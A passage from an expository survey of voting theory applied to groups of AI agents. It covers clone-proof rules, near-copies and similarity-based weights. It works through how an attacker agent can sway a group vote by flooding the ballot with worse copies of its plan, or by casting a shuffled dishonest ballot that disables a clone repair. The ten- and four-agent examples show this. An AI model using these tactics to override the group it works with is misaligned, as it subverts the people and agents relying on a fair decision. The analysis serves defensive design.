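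Plurality comes closest among these rules. Öztürk showed that it is the only one that satisfies two parts of composition consistency, which are that (1) copying one option never makes a different winner lose and (2) a winner still wins after gaining copies that every voter ranks below it. The Borda count satisfies the second but fails the first, as the example with nine worse copies of B showed. *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance* (2026) reaches a similar result with a single clone condition, which only plurality satisfies among the anonymous, neutral and consistent rules. Plurality is still not clone-proof, because it splits votes between copies that voters order differently.

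The conflict disappears if a rule can choose by lottery. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) gives an example in which a and b each have probability 1/2 before b′, a clone of b, joins. A rule that ignores clones must leave a with 1/2, but it can divide the rest between b and b′ in any way. If the rule would give b 2/3 and b′ 1/3 in a contest between the two alone, composition consistency requires probabilities of 1/2 for a, 1/3 for b and 1/6 for b′. A lottery might suit agents that vote often on small matters, but it could select the database-deleting plan even if that plan had only a small probability.

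Rules that return a full ranking, as leaderboards do, are subject to a stricter limit. Berker and colleagues proved that no anonymous rule of this kind can be composition-consistent. The two voters who rank x > y > z and z > y > x again show why. Both {x, y} and {y, z} are clone sets, so a composition-consistent rule would have to respect both groupings. Grouping x and y makes y > x > z one of the tied results, because the group ties with z and x ties with y. But grouping y and z rules that ranking out, because x can't come between them.

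#### Clone sets that are not copies

The repair can also group unrelated options. If b, c and d in the three-agent example are unrelated plans, the second agent may have ranked all three above a because it strongly dislikes a. The repaired count discards that information, which the ordinary Borda count uses.

Accidental clone sets are common in small groups. With three options, a ballot separates exactly one pair, the options in first and last place. A profile therefore has no clones only if each option is in the middle on at least one ballot. If the ballots are random, at least one clone set appears 78% of the time with three voters and 5% of the time with ten. A small group that expects honest proposals could reasonably prefer the ordinary Borda count, especially if it can control who adds options.

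### Should an option stay off the ballot to help its clones?

Copies can also affect a vote by withdrawing. Under plurality, Charlotte could have helped Michelle win the school election by not running. Berker and colleagues study this as a game in which each option decides for itself whether to run, as a human candidate would. The ballots are fixed, and each option wants the winner to be as close to itself as possible. The distance between two options depends on the size of the smallest clone set that contains both.

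Under a rule that ignores clones, running is a dominant strategy, meaning it is at least as good as staying out whatever the others do. Leaving ties aside, the argument has three steps. Let w be the winner if option a stays out.

1. Let K be the smallest clone set that contains both a and w. Without a, a member of K wins.
2. If a runs, a member of K still wins. If K contains every option that is running, this is automatic. Otherwise, it follows from the first condition of independence of clones.
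3. Every member of K is at least as close to a as w is, so a can't lose by running.

#### Making the safe choice obvious

A candidate may not know or believe this argument. In their 2022 paper, Berker and colleagues point out that a candidate who doubts the guarantee might drop out as a precaution, and that one who trusts it might still drop out to avoid blame from voters who don't. The 2025 paper suggests this may be one reason American parties still hold primaries to choose a single nominee for elections that use instant runoff.

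The economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard called obvious dominance. A strategy is obviously dominant if its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the best possible outcome of switching to another strategy. Someone can then see that the strategy is safe without working out what everyone else might do.

Running does not meet this standard in an ordinary instant-runoff election. In the twelve-voter profile, if a₂ runs, the worst outcome for it is a win for c, which happens if b stays out. If a₂ stays out, the best outcome for it is a win for its clone a₁. Staying out can therefore look attractive to a₂, even though it never helps.

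A composition-consistent rule can meet the standard if the count follows the tree. The groups compete first, and a₁ and a₂ decide whether to run only after their group has won. If a₂ then stays out, its best possible outcome is a win for a₁. If it runs, that is its worst possible outcome, so running is obviously dominant.

The 2022 paper instead tested whether an observer with very little computing power could follow the count and see that clones make no difference. Instant runoff and Ranked Pairs passed, and the Schulze method failed. A rule can pass this test and still elect the worse clone, as instant runoff does when it elects a₁.

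#### When one agent owns all the copies

The entry game assumes that each copy wants to win for itself. In the model used by Elkind and colleagues, a single manipulator decides how many copies to add and doesn't mind which of them wins. Independence of clones is enough to stop that manipulator when the copies are exact.

An attacker that wants a particular version to win is harder to stop. If one agent owns both a₁ and a₂, it can withdraw a₂, and a₁ then wins under all the clone-proof rules, including the composition-consistent version of Ranked Pairs. In the entry game, a₂ is a separate player and would never withdraw, because it prefers winning itself to a₁ winning.

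Composition consistency therefore protects the group only if someone else can put the safer version on the ballot. Suppose another agent submits a₂, and the attacker responds with nine more copies of a₁ that every agent ranks next to the original. Repaired instant runoff still elects a₂, because the ten harmful versions form a set of clones that loses to a₂ by 9 to 3.

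## Do the guarantees survive when copies are only nearly identical?

Independence of clones and composition consistency no longer apply if even one agent among a thousand, possibly the attacker, ranks another plan between two copies.

Delemazure examined how much protection remains in such cases, looking at pairs of options.

### Two ways to measure near-copies

The first measure, α, is the share of voters who do not rank the two options next to each other. The second, β, is the average number of options that voters place between them. This is also the average number of swaps between neighbouring options that it would take to bring the two together. If σᵢ(x) is x's place on voter i's ballot and there are n voters, then

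α = (number of voters with |σᵢ(x) − σᵢ(y)| > 1) / n

β = (1/n) × Σᵢ (|σᵢ(x) − σᵢ(y)| − 1).

Both measures are 0 for exact clones. With three options they are always equal, because at most one option fits between the other two.

On longer ballots, α and β can disagree. Delemazure gives an example with ten voters and 100 options. Nine voters rank a₁ and a₂ next to each other, but the tenth ranks a₁ first and a₂ last, with 98 options in between. For this pair, α is 0.1 and β is 9.8. Four voters place one option between a₁ and a₃, and the other six place none, so both measures are 0.4 for that pair. The closest copy of a₁ is therefore a₂ by α and a₃ by β.

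A low α is stronger evidence of copying on a long ballot than on a short one. A ballot ranking m options has m − 1 neighbouring pairs out of m(m − 1)/2 pairs, a share of 2/m. The average α over all pairs is therefore 1 − 2/m, whatever the voters prefer. With four options the average is 1/2, so there is always a pair that at least half the voters rank next to each other, even if nobody has copied anything. With 20 options the average is 0.9.

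### Why no majority rule can treat near-copies as clones

Suppose we extend the two conditions of independence of clones to every pair with an α below some small limit. Delemazure proved that no rule can meet them, however small the limit, if it follows the majority when only two options remain. The proof uses one profile with 2k + 1 voters:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| k | a > b > c |
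| k | c > b > a |
| 1 | a > c > b |

Options b and c are exact clones. Only the last voter separates a from b, so α is 1/(2k + 1) for that pair, and a large enough k brings it below any limit. In two-way votes, a beats both b and c, and c beats b, each time by k + 1 votes to k. Every possible winner leads to a contradiction:

1. If a wins, its near-copy b must win after a leaves. But c beats b.
2. If b wins, its clone c must win after b leaves. But a beats c.
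3. If c wins, its clone b must win after c leaves. But a beats b.

With k = 50, one voter out of 101 is enough to make the conditions impossible to meet. The same proof works for β because there are only three options.

The extended conditions may be too strict. Suppose b and c are on the ballot first and c is winning by one vote. Then someone proposes a, which a majority prefers to both. A sensible rule should elect a, but doing so would violate the conditions because a is a near-copy of the losing option b. Ballots alone can't show whether a new option is a trick or an improvement. Delemazure also suggests that it may be unreasonable to expect b to inherit a's victory when some voters rank a first and b last.

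### A weaker guarantee

Delemazure therefore tried a weaker condition, which requires that at least one of the two near-copies can be removed without changing whether one of the pair wins or which other options win. This rules out cases where either near-copy would win without the other but both lose when they run together. It still allows one near-copy to make the other lose, as long as the one causing the loss would also lose if it ran without the other.

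#### Four or more options

With four or more options, instant runoff, Ranked Pairs and Schulze all fail even the weaker condition, for any α above zero. One of Delemazure's profiles, here with 45 voters, shows how a near-copy can capture an instant runoff:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 10 | a > b > c > d |
| 10 | b > a > c > d |
| 10 | d > a > b > c |
| 11 | c > d > a > b |
| 2 | a > d > b > c |
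| 2 | b > d > a > c |

Suppose b is not on the ballot at first. Option a has 22 first-place votes, d has 12 and c has 11. Option c drops out, its ballots pass to d, and d beats a by 23 to 22.

After b joins, the two voters in the last row rank b first instead of d. This leaves d with only ten first places, so it drops out before c. d's ballots pass to a, which beats b by 33 to 12 in the last round. Only four voters separate a from b in their rankings, and the example still works with thousands of voters and the same four dissenters.

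Ranked Pairs and Schulze fail in a different way. In another of Delemazure's profiles, c beats a by a margin of 8 and wins when b is absent. When b, a near-copy of a, is added, it beats c by 12 and loses to a by far more. Under both rules, the chain from a through b to c then outweighs c's direct win over a, so a wins. Only thirteen voters rank another candidate between a and b, and the total number of voters can again be as large as we like.

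A different points scale doesn't generally help either. *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance* considers exact clones that voters order differently, with the same share p of voters in each like-minded group preferring the original to its clone. With three options and p above 1/2, a scale of 1, 1 − p and 0 points preserves the winners from before cloning. With four or more options and any p strictly between 0 and 1, the only scale that does so gives every place the same number of points, so all options tie.

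#### Three options, or a Condorcet winner

With only three options, Ranked Pairs and Schulze meet the weaker condition for every value of α, and instant runoff meets it up to α = 1/3, provided that the rule returns a single winner. The argument for instant runoff is short. Let a and b be the near-copies and c the third option:

1. If a or b drops out first, removing it beforehand changes nothing.
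2. If c drops out first, at most a third of the voters rank it first. At most another third rank it between a and b.
3. At least half of the voters who put c in the middle have the same near-copy on top. Suppose it is a.
4. If b leaves, a is ahead of c on at least 1 − 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/2 of the ballots. Ties aside, a wins.

The weaker condition is also easy to meet when there is a Condorcet winner. At least one of the two near-copies is not the Condorcet winner, and if that one is removed, the Condorcet winner still wins. This holds for every rule that elects Condorcet winners, however far apart the two options are. For Ranked Pairs and Schulze, Delemazure extended the result to profiles without pairwise ties in which the Smith set has at most three members. The Smith set is the smallest group of options that each beat every option outside it.

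*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found that most elections in its collection had a Condorcet winner. Ranked Pairs and Schulze should therefore rarely fail the weaker condition by accident, but an attacker who can add options may look for the cases where they do fail.

### Can a lottery avoid the problem?

The impossibility proof assumes that the majority always wins a two-way vote. A lottery doesn't have to follow this rule, and Delemazure suggests looking for one in which removing a near-copy changes the winning chances by an amount that depends on α.

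The simplest lottery already works this way. It draws one ballot at random and elects that ballot's first choice. Suppose x is withdrawn and y is its near-copy. Any voter who ranked x first and y second now supports y. The pair loses only the voters who ranked x first and another option between x and y, so its combined chance of winning falls by at most α. The disadvantage is that a plan with 10% of the first places has a 10% chance of winning, even if everyone else considers it dangerous.

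*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) proposes a lottery for choosing among AI models that depends on pairwise margins instead of first places. Adding "weaker clones", which are models indistinguishable from an existing model or strictly inferior to it, such as old checkpoints, doesn't affect the result once their share of the probability is added back to the original's. This guarantee covers the flawed copies that are so effective against the Borda count, but not a variant that is better in some comparisons and worse in others.

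### How often do near-copies change real votes?

Delemazure also measured near-copies in three collections of real ballots. The largest comes from the Habermas Machine. For each statement on the ballot, a language model writes 16 drafts, and the machine picks one by a Schulze vote on predicted rankings (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, 2026). The participants then rank four statements chosen this way.

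| Source of the ballots | Votes | Voters per vote | Options per vote | Votes with exact clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | 2,581 | 5 | 4 | 36.5% |
| Scottish local elections | 1,070 | 43 to 2,905 | 3 to 14 | 0% |
| Figure skating contests | 48 | 7 to 9 | 14 to 30 | 46% |

When five voters rank four options at random, exact clones appear only 17.3% of the time, so the Habermas Machine's rate is about twice what chance would produce. The likely reasons are that some statements were similar and that many groups largely agreed on the ranking. If all five people submit the same ranking, any two adjacent statements on it are clones, even if they have nothing in common.

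The Scottish elections show how easily exact clones can be lost in larger groups. Parties often put up several candidates, but no election had a pair that every voter ranked next to each other, even though Delemazure kept only complete ballots. On average, 24% of voters separated the closest pair in an election. Of the pairs that at most 20% of voters separated, 99.4% came from the same party, so a low α does indicate real similarity here.

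Delemazure then removed options and checked whether the guarantees held. The table gives the percentage of cases in which they did. The paper's caption calls these figures failures, but the text and the perfect scores of the clone-proof rules on exact clones show that they are successes. Two options count as near-copies here if at least one voter, but no more than 20% of voters, separates them. In a group of five, that means exactly one voter.

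| Ballots and rule | Exact clones | Near-copies, full condition | Near-copies, weaker condition | Removing any loser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Habermas Machine** | | | | |
| Instant runoff | 100% | 85% | 96% | 90% |
| Ranked Pairs | 100% | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| Borda count | 91% | 71% | 93% | 78% |
| Plurality | 91% | 73% | 92% | 74% |
| **Scottish elections** | | | | |
| Instant runoff | – | 94% | 100% | 93% |
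| Ranked Pairs | – | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| Borda count | – | 84% | 92% | 84% |
| Plurality | – | 84% | 87% | 68% |
| **Figure skating** | | | | |
| Instant runoff | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ranked Pairs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Borda count | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Plurality | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |

The first three columns count pairs of options, and the last counts votes in which removing any single loser would leave the result unchanged. In the Habermas Machine votes, one dissenter out of five cut the success rate of the clone-proof rules from 100% to about 84%, but these rules still did better than the Borda count and plurality. The skating contests are a weak test of the rules because most had a clear winner.

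The high scores for the weaker condition are only partly reassuring, because instant runoff also does well on pairs that are not similar. On the Habermas Machine ballots, it failed the condition for 5% of the pairs that two out of five people separated, but only 3% of the pairs that nobody ranked together. According to Delemazure, a pair of options that are very far apart often includes one that nearly everyone dislikes, and removing that option rarely changes the result.

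None of these ballots came from a known copying attack, so the percentages measure how often near-copies matter by accident. An attacker who chooses the copies could make them matter much more often.

#### Should the number of copies count?

Chooi and colleagues call clone-proofness "a brittle axiom" because it applies only to exact clones. They also question whether clone-proofness is desirable. Suppose the language model writes 99 neutral statements, which voters regard as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, a clone-proof rule like Schulze elects it. The 99 neutral statements count as one option, so the result doesn't reflect how unusual the insult is.

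Chooi and colleagues propose a veto that depends on how many statements a group prefers to the one it wants to block. A group with a share s of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer more than a share 1 − s of the available statements to it. A 49% minority could block the insult, because its members prefer 99% of the statements to it.

This would be dangerous if agents supplied the options themselves. In the ten-agent example with nine worse copies of B, the one agent that prefers B has 10% of the vote. It can block A because it prefers ten of the eleven options, or 91%, to A. The other nine agents cannot block B, because they prefer only A to B, which is 9% of the ballot, and they would need more than 10%. The number of copies is useful evidence only if the copies come from a source the voters trust, such as a language model they have agreed to use.

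### What if the attacker also votes?

As the previous section showed, one ballot can break up a clone set and change the winner under the repaired Borda count. An attacker can use this to make its copies count again.

It is easy to construct an example. Three agents rank A first, followed by five versions of plan B in order of quality. The fourth agent submitted all five versions, and its true ranking puts A last. If it votes honestly, the repaired count compares A with the whole B group, and A wins by 3 to 1. The fourth agent therefore casts this ballot instead:

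| Number of agents | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A > B₁ > B₂ > B₃ > B₄ > B₅ |
| 1 | B₁ > B₄ > B₂ > B₅ > A > B₃ |

No clone set is left. Any two neighbours on the first three ballots have something between them on the fourth, and the same is true of every longer run short of the whole ballot. The repair therefore has no effect, and the ordinary Borda count decides:

| A | B₁ | B₂ | B₃ | B₄ | B₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
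| 16 | **17** | 12 | 6 | 7 | 2 |

B₁ wins, although three of the four agents prefer A to every version of B.

The attacker has to both shuffle the versions and rank one of them below A. If it voted B₁ > B₂ > B₄ > B₅ > A > B₃, then B₁ and B₂ would still be clones, and so would B₄ and B₅. The repaired count would treat each pair as one option, and A would beat the first pair by 10 points to 9.

To disable the repair, an attacker needs only one dishonest ballot and one more version of B than would defeat A under the ordinary Borda count, so five versions instead of four. In the ten-agent vote, ten versions win without the repair and eleven win with it. The tenth agent can vote B₁ > B₄ > B₇ > B₁₀ > B₂ > B₅ > B₈ > B₁₁ > B₃ > B₉ > A > B₆, which leaves no clone sets and makes B₁ win by 101 to 100.

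Berker and colleagues acknowledge that one can reasonably question the repair's practical value when no actual clone sets exist. They expect clone sets to be common when the options are AI outputs or the voters are benchmarks, because variants of one model should perform similarly on each test. This is plausible for benchmarks, which have no stake in the result, but a voting agent may have a reason to break up a clone set.

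#### Could the rule merge near-copies too?

The repair could be made more tolerant by merging options that most voters rank together. Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Imperfect Clones in Elections*, studied how hard it is to find such groups. Groups that at least a given number of voters rank together are easy to find, because a program can check every run of neighbours on every ballot. Deciding whether there is a group of a given size that all voters rank almost together, with at most q other options in between, is NP-complete. Dividing all the options on the ballot into groups of near-copies is also NP-complete under either definition.

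These results matter less for a small group of agents, because a ballot with six plans has few possible groups of plans to check. Faliszewski and colleagues also give methods for sets with few outsiders that are fast enough when q is small.

Deciding which groups to merge is harder. In the four-agent example, three agents rank all the versions of B together, but the same three also rank A next to B₁. One of the four agents separates A from B₁, and one separates B₁ from B₂, so α is 0.25 for both pairs. β is 0.75 for A and B₁ and 0.25 for B₁ and B₂, but it is also 0.75 for B₃ and B₄, which are versions of the same plan. The group therefore can't tell from the ballots which options are copies and would need other evidence, such as the content of the plans.

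### Which protections does the attacker's ballot leave intact?

The theorems about exact clones offer little protection against an attacker who controls both the copies and a ballot, because that ballot can determine whether the theorems apply. Several other guarantees don't depend on how closely voters rank the copies together.

The strongest guarantee applies when there is a Condorcet winner. In the four-agent example, A beats B₃ by 4 to 0 and every other version by 3 to 1, so Ranked Pairs, Schulze and Split Cycle all elect A. The attacker can't change this with a different ballot, because its true ranking already puts A last and no ballot can do A more harm in a pairwise comparison. Another version of B could stop A from being the Condorcet winner only if at least half the agents preferred that version to A. The attacker would need a better proposal for that, because everyone who prefers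 A to B also prefers A to a worse copy of B.

Worse copies of the attacker's own option also fail without a Condorcet winner under several rules. Suppose every voter ranks the original x above its copy x′, but other options may come between them:

- **Instant runoff:** x′ has no first places while x remains, so it drops out without affecting any other option.
- **Schulze:** Anyone who ranks x′ above z also ranks x above z. Any path from x that passes through x′ to z can therefore go straight from x to z without becoming weaker. The copy adds no stronger path from x and removes no path to x, so it can't turn x into a winner.
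- **Split Cycle:** The same argument applies, because an option loses when a rival's margin over it is larger than the strength of every path back to the rival.

The Borda attack with visibly flawed copies therefore fails under these three rules, even when the copies are not clones. In Delemazure's profiles, where near-copies succeeded, some voters preferred the copy to the original. Twelve voters ranked b first in the instant-runoff profile, and ten preferred b to c and c to a in the profile for Ranked Pairs and Schulze. To use this method, an attacker has to write a variant that some voters prefer to the original and know roughly how they would rank it.

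The argument for Schulze does not cover worse copies of a rival. Split Cycle helps here because adding an option never removes a winner that a majority prefers to that option. Holliday and Pacuit call this guarantee stability for winners. It holds even if the new option resembles nothing on the ballot, because a new option can create majority cycles but can't remove any, so every loss that Split Cycle had discarded stays discarded. An attacker could still create a second winner by adding such an option, and the tiebreaker might then choose that winner.

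The attacker can also use its own ballot to rank a worse copy above the original, so the original is no longer ahead on every ballot. But one ballot changes a pairwise margin by at most two, so under Schulze or Split Cycle this can affect the result only when some of the deciding margins are nearly equal. Under the repaired Borda count, one ballot was enough to overturn a three-to-one majority.

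## Can a group discount options that look alike?

A group might be able to identify copies from the content of the options, though not from the ballots. An embedding model turns each text into a point in space and can place similar plans close together. The group can then give less weight to plans in crowded regions, so that ten versions of a plan count for little more than one.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that near-copies are common in generated text because a language model's answers cluster around a few basic ideas. The number of versions of each idea reflects the sampling process as much as anyone's preferences. A program can merge exact copies before the count. Near-copies are harder to merge because they differ by degrees, and any similarity cut-off leaves some just outside it.

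### Weights based on empty space

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, developed a discount for training language models on human feedback. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and a program turns their choices into a reward for each answer. The program is robust to approximate clones if a near-copy barely changes these rewards. Formally, for every set M of options and every tolerance δ > 0, there must be a distance ε > 0 such that two things hold whenever an option x′ joins within ε of some x in M:

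1. The rewards of x and x′ differ by at most δ.
2. The reward of every option in M changes by at most δ.

The definition assumes that the program knows exactly how often annotators prefer each option to each other option.

The standard method, regularised maximum likelihood, fits Bradley-Terry scores to the annotators' choices, with a penalty for extreme scores. Like a leaderboard, it ranks options in Borda order, so copies can change the result. Procaccia and colleagues prove this with an example in which the annotators' majorities form a cycle. An option's total below is the sum of the shares of choices that favour it over each option on the list, with 0.5 counted for its comparison with itself.

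| Option | Total without a copy | Total with an exact copy of c |
|---|---|---|
| a | **1.59** | 2.04 |
| b | 1.50 | **2.14** |
| c | 1.41 | 1.91 |

The copy of c adds 0.64 to b's total, because 64% of choices favour b over c, but it adds only 0.45 to a's total. Copying c therefore moves b ahead of a.

The weighted method gives each option y a weight w(y), which is the share of the space of possible options that lies closer to y than to any other option on the list. Exact copies split their share equally. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the two options' weights. The resulting rewards rank each option x by

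Σ_y w(y) × p(x ≻ y),

where p(x ≻ y) is the share of choices that favour x over y, and p(x ≻ x) is 1/2. This is a weighted Borda count. A low weight doesn't reduce an option's own score, but it reduces what other options gain by beating it.

Suppose the space is a square with sides of length 1 and options at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy of the third option joins at (0.9, 1), the first two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The third option and its copy together have a weight of 0.42.

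Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method meets their definition if annotators' rewards change only gradually with distance. The proof has three parts:

1. The near-copy changes the weights of the other options by an amount at most proportional to ε.
2. If the copy had exactly the same win rates as the original, splitting the original's weight between them would leave all the rewards unchanged.
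3. The copy's real win rates differ from the original's by an amount at most proportional to ε.

Together, these changes move the rewards by at most a constant times √ε. The constant in the proof grows as the smallest weight on the list shrinks, so the guarantee weakens as copies accumulate.

#### The Paris experiment

Procaccia and colleagues tested both methods on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, then simulated three types of annotator with different interests. A second dataset added a fourth topic, restaurants, as a near-copy of food. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons, and the results are averages over 20 training runs.

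Under the standard method, romance had the highest reward in the first dataset and art in the second. Under the weighted method, the average rewards stayed roughly the same.

The annotators' stated interests explain the switch. If annotators always follow these interests, 70% prefer art to food but only 40% prefer romance to food, so a second food topic helps art more. The experiment shows that the weights can correct this problem, but not how often it arises, because Procaccia and colleagues chose the topics and the annotators' interests themselves. They also point out that ordinary answers to the prompt may not fall into such distinct categories.

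### What happens when one of two options gets a copy?

In the vote from Berker and colleagues, 62 voters prefer a to b and 38 prefer b to a. Suppose a and b each start with half the weight, and b then splits its half equally with a copy. The table shows the average win rates with and without weights.

| Copy of b | Weights | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Equal | **0.560** | 0.440 |
| As good as b, so voters split evenly | Equal | **0.580** | 0.460 |
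| As good as b, so voters split evenly | Discounted | **0.560** | 0.440 |
| Slightly worse, so everyone prefers b | Equal | 0.580 | **0.627** |
| Slightly worse, so everyone prefers b | Discounted | 0.560 | **0.565** |

The discount completely removes the effect of the equally good copy, but b still wins when the copy is slightly worse. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that annotators choose almost at random between almost equally good options. In a ranking, however, a voter who finds the copy even slightly worse always places it lower, so b's win rate against the copy jumps from 50% to 100%.

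The discount does limit what worse copies can achieve. If k of them share b's half of the weight equally with the original, b wins when its share of the voters is above

1/4 + 1/(4(k + 1)).

The threshold is 50% without copies, 37.5% with one copy and 27.5% with nine, and it never falls below 25%. In the ten-agent example, plan B has 10% support, so no number of copies can make it win.

Weights based on empty space can make the attack easier, because they don't always split equally between an option and its near-copy. Suppose a and b are at opposite ends of a line, and a worse copy of b is just beside it, on the side facing a. The copy takes nearly all of b's former weight, and b wins nearly all of that weight by beating the copy. With just this one copy, b wins with any support above 25%.

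### Weights based on neighbours

Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, criticise this unequal split. In the square, after the near-copy joins, the original has a weight of only 0.025, while the copy has 0.395. If the copy moves onto the same point as the original, the two weights suddenly become equal. The weights also depend on where the designers draw the edge of the space, which is arbitrary.

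Berriaud and Wattenhofer instead set out requirements for the weights and found a method that meets them in ordinary Euclidean space. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, extended the approach to any measure of distance. Their main example is a news feed that an attacker floods with versions of one post. Besides giving every option some weight, a method must meet these requirements:

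- **Symmetry:** Options in equivalent positions get equal weights.
- **Fairness and continuity:** Options that are close together get similar weights, and small changes to the options cause only small changes in the weights.
- **Locality:** Near-copies of an option barely affect the weights of options that are at least a chosen distance from it.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer proved that also requiring an option and its near-copies to have the same total weight as the original had alone would conflict with symmetry and fairness. Suppose one option is far away and three are close together, so that the three share a weight of 1/2. If the three are equally far apart, each gets 1/6. If two of them almost coincide, those two get 1/8 each and the third gets 1/4. This difference remains however close together all three are, which violates fairness.

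#### How the method works

The simplest version of the 2026 method has four steps:

1. Choose a radius r and link every two options whose distance is at most r.
2. Put linked options in the same group if they have exactly the same links to all other options.
3. Give each group the same total weight and divide it equally among the group's members.
4. Repeat this for every radius from 0 to a maximum R, and average the results.

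In symbols, if w_r(x) is the weight of x at radius r, its final weight is

w(x) = (1/R) ∫₀ᴿ w_r(x) dr.

A computer can calculate this exactly and quickly, because the links change only when r reaches the distance between two options.

Suppose that plan A is ten units from every version of plan B, and that the ten versions of B are one unit from each other. Let R be 5. At radii below 1 there are no links, so A gets 1/11. At larger radii the versions of B form one group, so A gets 1/2. The average is

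w(A) = 1/5 × 1/11 + 4/5 × 1/2 ≈ 0.418.

The maximum radius makes a large difference:

| Maximum radius R | Weight of A with nine copies of B | Limit with ever more copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.418 | 0.400 |
| 10 | 0.459 | 0.450 |
| 20 | 0.275 | 0.225 |

The method treats every copy as a separate plan if the radius R is too small, and it treats A as another copy of B at many radii that are too large.

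#### A bound that ignores the number of copies

Berriaud and colleagues prove that an attacker's total weight has a limit that doesn't depend on the number of near-copies. Suppose there are m options before the attack and all the copies are within a distance ρ of the original. For the simple method above, the original and its copies together have at most

(the earlier weight of all options within R of the original, including itself) + 2m²ρ/R.

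This bound is often too loose to be useful. In Berriaud and colleagues' test feed, m was 26 and ρ was 0.05R, so the second term alone is 67.6, although a share of the total weight cannot exceed 1. With 26 posts, the bound can be informative only if ρ is less than a thousandth of R.

The simulations are more encouraging. With equal weights, a post and 20 variants of it took up close to half of the test feed. The new weights cut their share to about that of a few independent posts. In random feeds of 30 posts, the attacker's share levelled off as the number of variants grew. The posts in these feeds were points on a plane, so they didn't test whether the method recognises similar texts.

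### Who chooses the distance?

Berriaud and colleagues leave the choice of distance measure to the users. They say it should be transparent and agreed on, because it determines what counts as a copy. A discount based on content also isn't neutral between options, because the weights depend on the texts as well as the ballots. Whoever chooses the measure can therefore influence the result.

Ordinary text embeddings would be a poor way to judge which options are alike. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) shows that they measure topic and wording more than agreement. In one example, a statement about whether something should be legal had a similarity of 0.87 to a lightly edited version that took the opposite position, but only 0.82 to a paraphrase that took the same position.

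Blair and colleagues then built 875 tests of this kind from real participants' statements. Each test compared an original statement with a reworded one that took the same position and a similarly worded one that took the opposite position. Four widely used embedding models rated the statement with the same position as closer to the original in only 6% to 48% of the tests, whereas guessing would be right half the time. On ordinary data, the same models correctly predicted which of two statements a participant preferred 58% to 65% of the time, because people who agree often use similar words. An attacker could break this link between agreement and wording by rewording its copies, and two opposed plans with similar wording could end up sharing their weight.

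Training on such examples improved the predictions. When people had already voted on statements about the same topic, Blair and colleagues could also learn from those votes which differences mattered. In the example above, this changed the similarities to −0.74 for the reversed statement and 0.99 for the paraphrase. But attackers who cast some of those votes may also be able to influence the distance.

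### Can copies stay just out of reach?

An attacker who knows R can place copies slightly more than R apart, so that each counts as a separate option. Berriaud and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They respond that a message loses its persuasive effect as it becomes less similar to the original, so the defender can choose R to cover the messages that still reinforce the original.

That answer is weaker for a vote. A worse version of B helps B because voters rank it below B, not because it persuades anyone. The attacker can add irrelevant detail to the copies until they look quite different, and they will help B just as much if voters still rank them directly below B.

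The copies don't need gaps larger than R to escape the discount. Suppose the ten versions of B form a chain in which each is one unit from the next and the ends are nine units apart. Plan A is still ten units from all of them, and R is 5. At every radius below 5, no two versions have the same links, so each forms its own group. The weight of A falls from 0.418 to 1/11, as if there were no discount, and B wins the ten-agent vote again. The bound allows this because ρ is large for a long chain.

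### Does the discount punish honest agreement?

The test feed also contained six similar posts from independent users, and the method discounted them too. Berriaud and colleagues point out that this is unavoidable if the distance measure cannot distinguish genuine agreement from a coordinated campaign. This is a drawback in a news feed, because the number of people who post an opinion is evidence of support for it.

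Discounting similar options does less harm in a vote, where the ballots record support. If six agents independently propose almost the same plan, a weighted Borda count doesn't lower that plan's own score, and all six ballots count in full. The problem is more serious when plans look alike but differ in an important way, like the safe and dangerous plans for moving a database. If the method treats them as near-copies, the safe plan gains few points when agents rank it above the dangerous one.

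### Could the weights work with ranked ballots?

The simplest combination is a weighted Borda count. Each ballot gives an option w(y) points, instead of one, for every option y ranked below it. The group would have to fix the distance and R before anyone submits a plan, so that nobody can adjust them to favour a result.

The count would also need a correction for slightly worse copies. One possibility is to move comparisons between close options towards a tie. If x and y are a distance d apart, p(x ≻ y) could become

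1/2 + min(1, d/R) × (p(x ≻ y) − 1/2).

In the earlier vote with 62 and 38 supporters, with one worse copy of b, the same distances as before and R = 5, b wins by 0.577 to 0.564 without the correction. With the correction, a wins by 0.564 to 0.471. In the ten-agent vote, the correction also makes the chain attack harder but doesn't prevent it. If B is at one end of the chain, B needs 19 copies to win instead of nine.

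The method from Procaccia and colleagues comes closest to such a count because it ranks options by their weighted win rates. But they tested it on pairwise choices rather than ranked ballots, and annotators could not submit answers of their own. Berriaud and Wattenhofer designed their weights mainly for combining the tasks in a benchmark, where similar tasks resemble copied voters rather than copied options. No published study appears to have tested similarity weights in a ranked vote among agents that submit their own plans.

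Ranked Pairs, Schulze and Split Cycle already elect the majority's option in both the ten-agent vote and the vote with 62 and 38 supporters, without measuring how similar the options are. Weights might add some protection when there is no Condorcet winner and a near-copy changes the result under those rules. But they would have to work with pairwise majorities, and a weighted Borda count is not a model for how to do that.

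## What if an agent multiplies its votes instead of its options?

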